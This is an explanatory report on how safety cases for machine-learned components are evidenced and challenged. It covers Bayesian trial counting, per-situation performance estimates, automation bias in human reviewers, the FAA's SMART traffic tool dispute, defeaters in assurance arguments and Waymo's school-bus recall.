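Engineers usually have some evidence before a test begins, such as results from an earlier version, a proof of some properties or a record of careful development. Bayesian inference uses this evidence to assign a starting probability to each possible failure rate, then adjusts these probabilities as test results come in. Strong prior evidence can greatly reduce the number of trials needed, but an optimistic engineer could choose starting probabilities that almost guarantee success.

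Conservative Bayesian inference limits this danger. The assessor does not have to give a probability for every possible failure rate, only a single statement, such as being 90 per cent sure that the detector misses no more than one encounter in 100,000. Many sets of starting probabilities fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence. Let θ be the assessor's initial confidence that the miss rate is at most ε. The least favourable case is that the rate is exactly ε if the assessor is right and only just above the limit p if not. After n encounters without a miss, the probability that the detector meets the limit is then at least:

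*θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]*

With θ = 0.9, ε = 10⁻⁵ and p = 10⁻⁴, the result reaches 95 per cent after about 8,300 encounters, just over a quarter of the number the simple formula requires. With θ = 0.5, it takes about 32,700, which is more than the simple formula requires. Prior evidence therefore reduces the testing needed only if it is strong. The Bayesian 95 per cent has a slightly different meaning from the earlier one. It is the probability that the detector meets the limit, while the earlier figure is based on how likely a detector at the limit is to fail the test.

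The assessor still has to defend the 90 per cent. A long record of similar products from the same process might support it for conventional software. With a learned component, good records of the data and training may show that the team was careful, but nobody has a reliable way to convert that into a probability that the miss rate is below one in 100,000. A critic who rejected the original claim could reject the starting confidence for the same reasons. But the assessor and the critic now at least disagree about one stated number, and both can calculate how much testing each value would require.

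### What breaks the calculation

The trial-count formula assumes that encounters are independent. Suppose a team records them in groups of ten, each group on the same road, in the same light and with the same actors, and the detector always passes or fails a whole group together. The 30,000 encounters then count as only 3,000 independent trials, which support a miss rate of one in 1,000. The team can reduce the problem by spreading its tests over more roads, people and days. It can also count each group as a single trial, which avoids overstating the evidence but makes testing take longer.

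The formula also assumes that each condition is as common in the tests as in real driving. Suppose all the tests take place in clear weather, where the detector never misses, but 5 per cent of real encounters happen in fog, where it misses one in 100. The overall miss rate is then 5 × 10⁻⁴, five times the limit, even though the detector missed nothing in testing. Including fog in the right proportion would put about 1,500 of the 30,000 encounters in fog, enough to support a limit of only about one miss in 500 there. The stricter fog limit discussed earlier, one miss in 100,000, would require about 300,000 encounters in fog. If fog is present for 5 per cent of driving time, collecting them would take about 60 million hours of ordinary driving.

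Simulation can supply encounters quickly and safely, including ones too dangerous to stage. But ten million simulated encounters without a miss are evidence of a very low miss rate only in the simulator. If simulated pedestrians stand out from the background more clearly than real ones, the real miss rate could be much higher, and more simulations would not reveal it. To validate the simulator for this purpose, a team could rebuild real scenes in it, including many in which the detector missed someone, and check whether the detector also misses the simulated person. Realistic pictures are not enough, because a simulated scene can look convincing to people and still be easier for the network than the real one.

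Engineers need to examine what comes out of a simulator, as the rules published for a self-parking car show. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, estimate how far to trust the car's obstacle detector under the current light, weather and speed. To refine the operating conditions, they used a learning method to turn simulation results into rules. One pair of rules covers heavy rain at speeds above about 57 km/h. If the fog values are visibility in metres, as in the paper's list of conditions, these rules allow the car to operate when visibility is below about 2,600 metres but not when it is better. There may be an explanation, such as few simulated runs in those conditions, but an engineer would have to find it before relying on the rules.

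Finally, test results apply to the version that the team tested. Retraining changes the parameters, and a network that now detects more people in the rain may miss some it used to detect at night. Strictly, the team must then start counting test hours again from zero. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving eight hours a day takes over five weeks to cover 300,000 hours, so a team that retrains every month would never reach that total.

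Developers can record the camera images and run each new version on them. This works fairly well for a network that only detects objects, but less well for one that steers, because a different decision early in the encounter would have changed the later images. The recordings also lose much of their value as a test once developers use them for training, and developers most want to train on the images that an earlier version got wrong. Another option is conservative Bayesian inference, in which the old version's results can support some initial confidence in the new one. The team then has to argue that the change was small in its effects as well as in the amount of new data.

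### Estimating performance by situation

CUBICS, a method Herd and colleagues published in 2026, keeps a separate estimate for each combination of conditions such as rain, wind and time of day. It is meant for data from real driving, including data from "shadow mode", in which a network runs in the vehicle and its outputs are recorded but do not control anything.

For each situation, CUBICS counts the successes, r, and failures, s, and calculates three numbers:

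*belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)*

Belief, disbelief and uncertainty add up to 1, and uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate. The estimated success rate is the belief plus a share of the uncertainty, half by default. With no data, the uncertainty is 1, so the default estimate is 0.5.

The vehicle may not be able to identify its situation with certainty. If it assigns an 80 per cent probability to rain, CUBICS adds 0.8 of each success or failure to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. CUBICS calculates an overall figure by weighting each situation's estimate by how often the situation occurs, and it carries the uncertainty through the calculation.

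Herd and colleagues first tried the method on an artificial example with eight situations and known failure rates. After 5,000 simulated cycles, the estimates had moved close to the true rates, though they remained less certain for rare situations. This shows that the calculation works when its assumptions hold.

They then applied it to the object detector YOLOv12 and 10,000 road images labelled by weather and time of day. The table shows how many of the people in the images the detector found.

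| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The detector has a serious weakness in fog at dawn or dusk that the average does not show. Herd and colleagues say there is too little data for this situation, and that a team should restrict the vehicle or collect more. That is sensible, but the result is already hard to attribute to chance. If the detector's true rate there were 65 per cent and the 22 people were independent trials, it would do this badly less than once in 10,000 samples. They may not be independent, though, because several people can appear in the same image.

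The combined estimate for all situations is also 65.3 per cent. Its uncertainty is about 21 times that of the simple average but still below 0.002, so an engineer who looked only at the combined figure would notice little. The separate estimates for each situation are more useful, because a team can use them to recalculate the overall rate for a place with more fog or rain and to see where additional tests would help most.

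Herd and colleagues also tested how sensitive the estimates are. Changing the default share of the uncertainty from 0.1 to 0.9 moved the estimate for fog at dawn or dusk from 21.7 to 28.3 per cent, but hardly changed the one for clear days. Wrongly assigning clear-day results to a rare, difficult situation made the detector look better in that situation, and even a few such mistakes had a visible effect. A vehicle that is poor at recognising fog could therefore collect evidence that overstates its performance in fog.

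CUBICS does not reduce the number of trials needed for a strict limit. A team that used its default settings and saw no misses would need 29,955 encounters in a situation to be 95 per cent sure that the miss rate there is at most one in 10,000. The simple formula gives almost exactly the same number. Ten conditions with three values each would create 59,049 situations, most of them with little or no data. Herd and colleagues suggest grouping related situations, but the team would then have to argue that the detector performs similarly throughout each group.

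The method still assumes that trials within each situation are independent. Herd and colleagues note that misses may cluster among people in dark clothes at night, and that CUBICS counts a distant, half-hidden pedestrian the same as a close and visible one. CUBICS also gives old results as much weight as new ones, even if performance has drifted. It gives no estimate for situations that nobody included, so the overall figure can look reassuring while an unlisted hazard remains.

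### What each kind of evidence supports

In a hazard claim, proofs and tests mainly help show whether a feature works, and only under the conditions they cover. They can also help show whether the feature creates new hazards if the team looks for harmful side effects, such as false alarms. They cannot show that the designers chose the feature because of the hazard, so that part of the claim depends on development records.

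| Evidence | Hazard identified | Causal account | Feature chosen for the hazard | Feature works | No unacceptable new hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about the network alone | No | No | No | Partly, for the stated inputs and outputs | Partly, if it rules out a particular harmful output |
| Proof about the network and vehicle together | No, because engineers must specify the hazard first | Partly, since a counterexample shows a path to the hazard | No | Yes, if the model matches real use | Only for hazards in the model |
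| Trials in real conditions | Sometimes, if a test reveals an unlisted hazard | Partly, if testers investigate the failures | No | Yes, up to the failure rate that the number of trials supports | Partly, if testers also count false alarms |
| Trials in simulation | Sometimes, within what the simulator can represent | Partly, if testers vary one condition at a time | No | Only as far as the team has validated the simulator | Partly, with the same limit |
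| Prior evidence combined with trials | No | No | No | Yes, with fewer trials if the prior evidence is strong | Only if the trials measure side effects |
| Estimates by situation, as in CUBICS | No | Partly, by showing where failures are more common | No | Yes, in situations with enough data | Partly, if the team also tracks false alarms |

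## When a person makes the final decision

A maker that cannot gather enough proofs or trials for a learned component may argue that it needs fewer, because the tool only recommends and a person decides. This argument can be sound. If a reviewer stops nine of every ten wrong recommendations, the tool can be wrong ten times as often without causing more harm. EASA accepts the principle for tools whose output somebody else checks fully and independently. But the maker must then show that the reviewer stops nine in ten, which is also hard.

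### What makes a person a protection

A person counts as a protection against a tool's errors only under certain conditions:

1. They have enough time to notice an error, decide what to do and act.
2. They have information that does not come from the tool.
3. They have the authority to refuse the tool's advice, in practice as well as on paper.
4. They have learned what the tool does and how it tends to go wrong.
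5. They actually catch errors, at a rate that somebody has measured.

Pilots taxiing past a "No Entry" sign can see the sign themselves, so they can notice when the alerting system has missed it. A traffic manager who sees only the tool's forecast has nothing to compare it with. Even staff with the authority to refuse the tool's advice will probably do so less often than they should if they must explain every refusal in writing but can accept with one click.

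Letting people refuse a tool's advice can also cause harm, as it did at Überlingen when one of the pilots followed the controller instead of TCAS. An assessor therefore has to count how often people reject good advice as well as how often they accept bad advice.

Time, information, authority and training make it possible for reviewers to catch an error, but they do not show how often reviewers do so. One way to measure this is to plant wrong recommendations among real ones in a simulator. If reviewers catch all of 29 planted errors, the formula for trials without a failure gives 95 per cent confidence that they miss at most one in ten. This takes far less testing than 30,000 encounters on a test track. But the planted errors have to resemble the tool's real ones and be rare, because staff who expect an error every few minutes will check more carefully than staff who have not seen one for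 a month.

### The pilot response that Boeing assumed

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. Programmers wrote its rules, so it was not a learned component. False sensor readings set it off repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

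In a September 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined Boeing's hazard assessment of MCAS. Boeing had rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic. The rating relied on assumptions about how pilots would respond, which FAA guidance allowed. Boeing assumed that they would recognise the unwanted movement, pull against it, use the trim switches to relieve the force on the controls and, if necessary, follow a memorised procedure to cut off the trim motor.

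Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but the NTSB found that these tests reproduced only the unwanted movement and not the sensor fault behind it. A false reading from that sensor also makes the control column shake to warn of a stall and triggers messages that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The pilots on the accident flights therefore had several problems to recognise at once, rather than the single problem in the tests.

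The NTSB compared the assumptions with what the crews did on the two flights that crashed and on a Lion Air flight the day before the first crash, when the same aircraft had the same fault but landed safely. The crews responded differently from one another, and none responded as assumed. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require Boeing to consider how all the alerts together affect pilots, and that the FAA develop better methods, with help from human-factors experts, to validate such assumptions.

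The pilots had the authority to switch the motor off, but they had little time, and Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual. The assessment's assumption that pilots would respond also made it easier to justify a design that depended more on them. Aviation practice does not accept a design in which a single fault can cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophic rating should have ruled out a function that relied on one sensor at a time.

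### How people perform with an imperfect aid

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. It leads to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the tool did not flag it, and errors of commission, when they follow advice that other information contradicts.

In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested how people respond when an automated aid misses an event or gives a wrong instruction. Students watched instruments in a simple flight simulation, some with an aid and some without. The aid was usually right, and the instruments were always right. When the aid failed to flag a set of events, the students using it responded to only about 59 per cent of them, compared with about 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, although the instruments showed that it was wrong.

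A safety case that used the figure for people working alone would therefore have put the human miss rate at 3 per cent, when people missed 41 per cent of the events that the aid had also missed. The same problem arose with the driver in fog.

Even with these figures, people can do better with the aid than without it. Suppose that students respond to every event the aid flags and to 59 per cent of those it misses. If the aid misses 5 per cent of events, a student using it misses about 2 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for a student alone. The aid makes performance worse only if it misses more than about 7 per cent. Trusting a reliable aid can be reasonable, but people who trust it are less likely to catch its errors.

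In 2005 Metzger and Parasuraman tested experienced air traffic controllers in a simulator with an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the aid worked, the controllers did better and had a lower mental workload. When it was imperfect, they were better at detecting a particular conflict without it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that automation bias affects both experts and beginners, in teams and individually, and that training or instructions do not prevent it. They also found that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention.

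All this work is older than today's learned tools, and its error rates depend on the task and on how often the aid was wrong. A maker could not use the 59 per cent from a student experiment in a safety case for a railway control room. But the results are a good reason to measure how often the people who will use the tool catch its errors in the job they will do, rather than assume they will catch nearly all of them.

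### The FAA's SMART tool

The argument that a person makes the final decision is central to a current American dispute over the FAA's Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), which recommends routes and schedules for airline flights. It combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, airport capacity and controller staffing, to predict where traffic will build up. In June 2026 the FAA awarded a 12-year contract worth nearly $876 million to Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company that already sold similar software to airlines. MeriTalk reports that SMART is an enhancement within a second platform, covered by the same contract, that will replace the FAA's ageing system for managing traffic flow.

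The FAA wanted to start quickly. Jalopnik's *FAA Announces AI Models To Fix Its Safety And Congestion Issues* quotes Steve Fulton, an adviser to the FAA, as saying that its airline partners thought the agency was "going too fast". At that time, the FAA planned to start by using SMART only for traffic above 24,000 feet. On 21 September it began limited use around Washington, at Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports. It later added control centres in Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami, according to an Ars Technica article quoted in Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026). On 10 November it extended the system to all 22 of the country's en-route control centres.

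AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* describes how FAA specialists in Washington analyse SMART's output and forward recommendations to the agency's command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, which sends them to individual control facilities. Local managers there decide whether to adopt them, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. The FAA said that by 10 November the system had helped to reroute 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel (about 300 litres) on each.

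Three days later a telecommunications failure stopped flights across the country for nearly five hours, and the timing raised suspicions about SMART. Ryan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* that the FAA ruled SMART out, noting that it does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, later told a House subcommittee on 1 December that a preliminary analysis had traced the failure to a contractor's faulty installation of a network router, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*.

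### The case that people decide

The FAA and Air Space Intelligence have consistently said that people make the decisions. Phillip Buckendorf, the company's chief executive, says in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that SMART is for traffic managers, who plan the overall flow of traffic, and that "the machine never makes a decision". Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called it essentially "dumb AI" and says that controllers remain in charge.

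This is a substantial argument, because a poor route from SMART does not make two aircraft collide unless the controllers and the other protections against collision also fail, and those protections do not depend on who or what chose the route. Traffic managers were rerouting flights around storms long before SMART existed. Dave Riley, a retired controller with more than 20 years at the FAA, plays down the danger for much the same reason, though he is sceptical of the tool's benefits. In WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026), he calls it "another tool in the toolbox" and says it will do little about the shortage of controllers.

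Specialists using SMART also have more time than the 737 MAX pilots had. Much of SMART's planning concerns traffic hours or days ahead, so a specialist can usually take a few minutes to question a recommendation. Specialists have less time when the system updates its forecasts during the day and a storm is already closing routes.

It is harder to tell whether the reviewers have independent information. The Washington specialists work from information that the platform itself assembles, so if a weather feed is out of date, the recommendation and the display they use to check it could be wrong in the same way. Local managers presumably have their own weather displays and know their airspace, so their check may be more independent than the specialists'.

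Several reviewers are not necessarily much better than one. Suppose that the specialists, the command centre and the local managers would each catch half of the wrong recommendations that reach them. Only one in eight would get through. But if the command centre and the local managers each catch only one in ten because they assume that the specialists have already checked, about 40 per cent would get through. The review by Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in teams, which suggests that this concern is realistic.

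### What the lawmakers asked

More than two dozen House Democrats wrote to Duffy and Bedford on 9 October, asking them to pause SMART (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They said they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports and knew of no effort to train aviation safety staff to use the tool. They also said that some of these staff had received a few days' notice of the launch and others none. They cited the 2010 review on automation bias and pointed out that controllers are already overworked.

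Many of the letter's questions concern whether people can act as a safeguard. The lawmakers asked how much weight staff should give to a recommendation, whether they can override it after local leaders have accepted it, and how the FAA records these decisions. The question about overriding matters because accounts of the process differ. AVweb reports that local managers decide, but according to the article on Slashdot, local controllers do. A controller who thinks a reroute will overload their airspace needs to know which account is right.

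In their letter, the lawmakers also asked whether the FAA had completed and signed a Safety Risk Management Document, its formal record of a change's hazards and how it will control them. They asked how the FAA had validated the AI models, and how SMART performs in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage. White House rules treat AI in traffic control systems as "high-impact", which requires testing before use, an independently reviewed impact assessment and adequate training. The lawmakers asked whether the FAA had put SMART in that category. The agency could argue that a planning tool does not control traffic, but it would have to document that determination.

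On 13 October, 23 Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate. MeriTalk reports that they wanted the GAO to examine the FAA's risk assessments, performance standards and training. They also worried that SMART might "hallucinate" safety-critical information. The public descriptions of SMART concern predictions of traffic and weather, where an ordinary forecasting error seems more likely than the invented facts that language models are known for.

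On the day SMART started, Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, called for the FAA to suspend it. Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'* quotes him as saying he had learned that controllers had no say in the design and no training before the launch. The controllers' union also said it could not judge the tool's effect on its members because it had not taken part in the design, testing or implementation. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that a conversation with Bedford eased some of Beyer's worries. He still signed the October letter, and in a statement with it, reported in FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*, he asked for feedback from controllers and independently verified testing.

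The lawmakers had understood that a 90-day evaluation around Washington would come before wider use. Ninety days from 21 September is 20 December, but the FAA expanded SMART nationwide after 50 days. AVweb notes that the agency's announcement did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training. On 24 November a group of 24 House Democrats wrote again, objecting to the "sudden expansion of a largely untested system". They asked what data the FAA had used to validate SMART and what would keep air traffic control running if it failed. They also cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns.

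The lawmakers asked the FAA for an answer by 30 November. According to CNA, the FAA declined to comment to the press and said that it would respond directly to the lawmakers. FedScoop's report on Bedford's testimony the day after the deadline does not mention a reply, and neither does MeriTalk's *Duffy Prioritizes Network, Cloud, and Automation in $50.1B FAA Request*, which covers a Senate hearing on 2 December. The FAA may have answered privately, and it may have a thorough safety assessment that the lawmakers have not seen.

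### "Addresses a hazard" and "creates none"

The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. One claim is that a tool addresses a hazard, and the other is that it avoids creating one. A tool that only saves fuel does not need to address a hazard, but it must not create an unacceptable new one. That requirement is broader than innocuity, which covers only extras.

It is unclear whether the FAA claims that SMART addresses a hazard. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that the tool "isn't meant to improve safety" but to reduce delays and cancellations. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, emphasises efficiency too, but it also states that controllers keep aircraft safely separated and that "SMART helps them do that". It adds that SMART identifies "potential conflicts before they occur".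 In air traffic control, a conflict usually means two aircraft on course to pass too close together, but here the FAA seems to mean clashes between flight plans and available capacity. The airlines' trade association has praised the tool's "potential to strengthen safety".

If the FAA did want to make a hazard claim, a plausible hazard would be that a sector (the block of airspace that one controller or a small team handles) has more aircraft than its controllers can manage, so they might fail to notice two aircraft converging. SMART would address this hazard by predicting the overload early enough for managers to move some flights. To show that it works, the FAA would need to compare how often sectors exceed their safe capacity with and without SMART, on days with similar traffic and weather. It would also need to count overloads in neighbouring sectors, since rerouted flights may overload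 those instead.

The published results do not measure any of this. A flight can save 10 minutes by taking a shorter route through a busier sector. The number of flights is also too small to show much about safety. Even if none of the 180 reroutes caused a safety problem, that would show only that fewer than about one in 60 do, at 95 per cent confidence and assuming the reroutes were independent.

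The claim that SMART creates no unacceptable hazard needs different evidence, starting with a list of ways it could do harm. Because SMART does not feed the control system, it cannot pass bad data straight into the controllers' equipment, but it could still do harm through people who act on its advice. The table gives possible examples, which do not come from any FAA assessment.

| Possible new hazard | What might stop it | Evidence the FAA would need |
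|---|---|---|
| A wrong forecast sends too many flights into one sector | Reviewers reject the advice, or controllers slow or hold traffic | Forecasts compared with what happened, and a test with planted errors |
| Old weather data lead to a route through a storm | Local managers, airline dispatchers and pilots see the storm | Tests with delayed and missing data |
| Frequent small changes add to controllers' work | Managers limit the number of changes | Workload measured in the affected sectors before and after |
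| SMART fails at a busy time, after staff have come to depend on it | Staff return to older tools and procedures | Drills with SMART switched off |

The FAA may not need all this evidence. If its assessment found that a bad recommendation can cause nothing worse than a delay, whatever the reviewers do, a modest set of tests could be enough. But if it rated the risk as low because reviewers will catch bad recommendations, the rating depends on an assumed human response, as Boeing's did. The FAA would then need to know how many of SMART's wrong recommendations its reviewers stop in a normal working week, with their actual staffing and workload.

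## How the claim is challenged before and after deployment

The lawmakers who questioned SMART had to ask from outside whether its reviewers would stop a bad recommendation. Safety engineers try to collect such doubts before a system enters service. They use the term "defeater" for a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence in a safety case. If they miss a defeater, a system failure may reveal it, and someone then has to work out how much of the hazard claim the failure refutes.

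### Three places to attack an argument

Suppose a carmaker stages 3,000 encounters with pedestrians and its car brakes in time in all of them. The carmaker concludes that on the road the car will fail to brake in time for at most one pedestrian in 1,000. By the trial-count formula, 3,000 encounters are enough to support that limit with 95 per cent confidence, provided the staged encounters resemble real ones.

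*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) classifies defeaters by what they attack. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. For example, a trial fleet might miss six pedestrians in its first 1,000 real encounters. If the claim were true, the probability of this would be below 0.1%.

An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. For example, the staged pedestrians in a test may all have walked out from an open pavement, but on real roads children run out from between parked cars. The conclusion could then be wrong even if the test results are accurate.

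An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence. For example, an assessor who reads the test logs might find that the engineers recorded a success whenever the car stopped, even if the test driver had braked first.

Each defeater needs a different response. The carmaker could answer the last one by counting the results again from the brake data, and the one about running children by staging more encounters. Neither would help with the six misses, for which the carmaker would have to improve the car, withdraw the claim, or show that the misses happened outside the stated operating conditions.

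### How Assurance 2.0 handles defeaters

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby made the search for defeaters a regular part of writing a safety case. They also want the argument to be largely deductive, so that if the supporting claims are true, the main claim must be true. To argue from staged encounters to real ones, the carmaker would have to state as a separate claim that the two are alike in every way that affects braking. A reviewer could then challenge that claim directly.

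Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) show how this works in a set of safety case templates for autonomous systems, written for the British defence ministry's research laboratory. Engineers write each defeater into the case beside the step it casts doubt on, then add claims and evidence to answer it. For example, if the defeater is that no pedestrian ran in the staged tests, the team might add a claim that the car brakes for running children, supported by its own tests. Reviewers can challenge the new claim too. If the team can't answer a defeater, it has to change the system, narrow the claim or openly accept the doubt.

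Reviewers can also write a counter-case, a full argument that the claim is false. This partly answers Leveson's complaint about confirmation bias, because someone is assigned to argue against the claim. Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops on their templates, where defence staff and outside experts from the United States and Germany looked for defeaters.

The search for doubts about a safety case has to stop at some point. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes the test in Assurance 2.0 as a "practical indefeasibility criterion". Roughly, the people responsible must be confident that no credible doubt remains that would change their decision. This is a sensible aim, but they could also become confident by not looking very hard. The safety case alone may not show how thorough the search was, so the record should include who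 looked, what they had access to and which doubts they raised. A company could also plant a few known flaws in the argument and count how many the reviewers find, as it might plant errors to test the people who check a decision tool.

### Putting a number on confidence

A safety case may contain hundreds of claims, some better supported than others, and a manager would like one figure for confidence in the whole case. Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate it. Typically, an expert assigns a degree of confidence to each piece of evidence, and a formula combines these into a degree of confidence in the main claim.

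Graydon and Holloway examined 12 such proposals in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017). The inventors usually supported a method with an example that gave a plausible answer, and seldom tested it in experiments or against past projects. Graydon and Holloway altered the examples and found that the methods could give implausible answers. They concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

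Two simple formulas, not taken from the study, illustrate how this can happen. Suppose a system has 20 hazards, and engineers are 99 per cent confident that they have controlled each of 19 but only 10 per cent confident about the last. The average is about 95 per cent, although the system probably has an uncontrolled hazard. Multiplying the figures avoids this fault, but the result depends on how the hazards are divided. If the engineers are 99 per cent confident about each of the 20 hazards, the product is 82 per cent. If they then split each hazard into two and remain 99 per cent confident about each half, the product falls to 67 per cent, although the system hasn't changed.

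Bloomfield and Rushby respond by separating questions that a single figure combines. They first check that the argument is logically sound and that each piece of evidence is strong enough for its claim. Judging the strength of the evidence may involve probabilities. They then consider the defeaters and the doubts that remain. In their view, no single measurement can express confidence in the whole case. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly describe the "calculus of confidence" as a research topic, and expect that engineers will often just judge whether they have dealt with each doubt well enough.

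A defender of the numerical methods could argue that unaided expert judgement has not had much validation either, and that a number at least shows where two experts disagree. That is a fair reason to use numbers within a review, but a weaker reason to let a total decide the outcome, because an implausible total may be hard to recognise in a large case. The criticism applies less to conservative Bayesian inference because it concerns one measurable failure rate rather than the soundness of a whole argument.

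### Who does the reviewing

An independent reviewer can find defeaters that the authors missed because they share the same assumptions. The reviewer needs access to the evidence, including tests that went badly, and the competence to understand it. The reviewer should also have no stake in the result, but few reviewers meet all three conditions.

A regulator can demand a company's records and explanations. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) concerns how cars run by Waymo, a driverless taxi company, behave near school buses. NHTSA asked for video of each incident, including the 30 seconds before and after any apparent violation, along with the paths the software had planned and the movements it had predicted for other road users. It also asked for an explanation of each decision, the results of all relevant tests, even in draft, and the reason for every relevant design change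 since March 2020. A company that does not answer fully can face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. But American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so NHTSA usually makes such demands only after something has gone wrong. It also depends on the company to explain how the software works.

A company can hire an assessor with the right expertise to work before deployment. However, the company pays the fee and may hire somebody else next time, so the assessor has an interest in keeping the client satisfied. A contract can reduce this conflict of interest if it guarantees access to raw data, sets a fee that does not depend on the result, and lets the assessor report serious concerns to a regulator. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that government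 bodies or accredited third parties check each safety case, and that a registry then store the approved versions so that oversight bodies could see what a company changed between them. Accreditation helps to establish an assessor's competence, but it does not remove the interest in keeping a client.

The public has no right to see most of the evidence, and few people could use it to evaluate a neural network. But people see the system in use, and most have no financial interest in its approval. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports prompted the agency's investigation. Much of the later evidence came from cameras on the school district's buses, so Waymo did not control it. However, the public sees failures and seldom knows how many encounters went well.

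### What an incident refutes

An incident is a defeater that occurs after deployment, but people often disagree about which part of the hazard claim it contradicts. The table uses imagined findings about a driverless car that passes a stopped school bus.

| What the incident may refute | What investigators would find |
|---|---|
| The list of hazards | Nobody considered that a child might cross in front of a stopped bus |
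| The causal account | The designers expected the car to miss the flashing lights, but it saw them and drove on for another reason |
| The design feature | A rule tells the car to stop, but a different rule can overrule it |
| The implementation | The design is right, but a software fault prevents it from working |
| The claimed rate | The car fails in a way the designers expected and accepted, but more often than they claimed |

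One failure does not usually refute the claim that a tool is "designed to address" a hazard, because the claim allows for residual risk. If a maker claims at most one miss in 10,000 encounters, a system exactly at that limit has a 95 per cent chance of at least one miss in 30,000. It would average three misses over those 30,000 encounters, and its chance of ten or more is about one in 900, so if ten occur, the claimed rate is almost certainly too low.

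The cause of a failure can matter more than the number of failures. A single incident refutes a claim that the hazard list is complete if it involves an unlisted hazard. A single incident also refutes a claim about a feature if investigators find that the feature could never have worked in the conditions the claim covers. Repeated failures refute the claim when they occur more often than the stated rate allows, or when they share a cause the design does not address. Once a maker knows about such a cause, it can no longer attribute the next failure to chance.

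A collision in Santa Monica, California, shows how hard the judgement can be. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school, causing minor injuries. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that, according to preliminary findings by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the girl had got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly in front of it, and the Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph when it braked. Waymo said the car slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her, and that the company's model predicts an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

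If Waymo's figures are right, the braking worked and reduced the harm. The collision would not refute a claim that the car is designed to brake for people who step out, but it could refute a claim about how the car drives near schools. A careful driver who saw children, a crossing guard and a line of stationary cars might already have been going slower than 17 mph, and Waymo's comparison with a human "in this same situation" may not account for that. NHTSA is examining how Waymo intends its cars to behave in school zones, including their speed, so it is questioning what the cars are required to do as well as how they brake.

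### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Driving past is a hazard even if nobody is in the way. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses in Atlanta and in Austin, Texas.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December, gives the company's explanation. Waymo's software includes features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. After a software release dated 20 August changed how the car predicts what others will do, these features sometimes treated a car that was stopping for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and made it drive on to clear the path. They had not caused this behaviour before the release, which most of the fleet received in mid-September.

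According to this account, Waymo had identified the hazard and had a feature to address it, since the cars did yield to the buses. But another feature, which kept the cars out of a bus's way, could override it. That behaviour is normally good and became dangerous only in combination with the new predictions. It is unclear from the filing whether the prediction method was learned. Either way, tests of the prediction method alone could have shown an improvement without revealing the problem, which would have appeared only in tests of the whole car near a stopped school bus.

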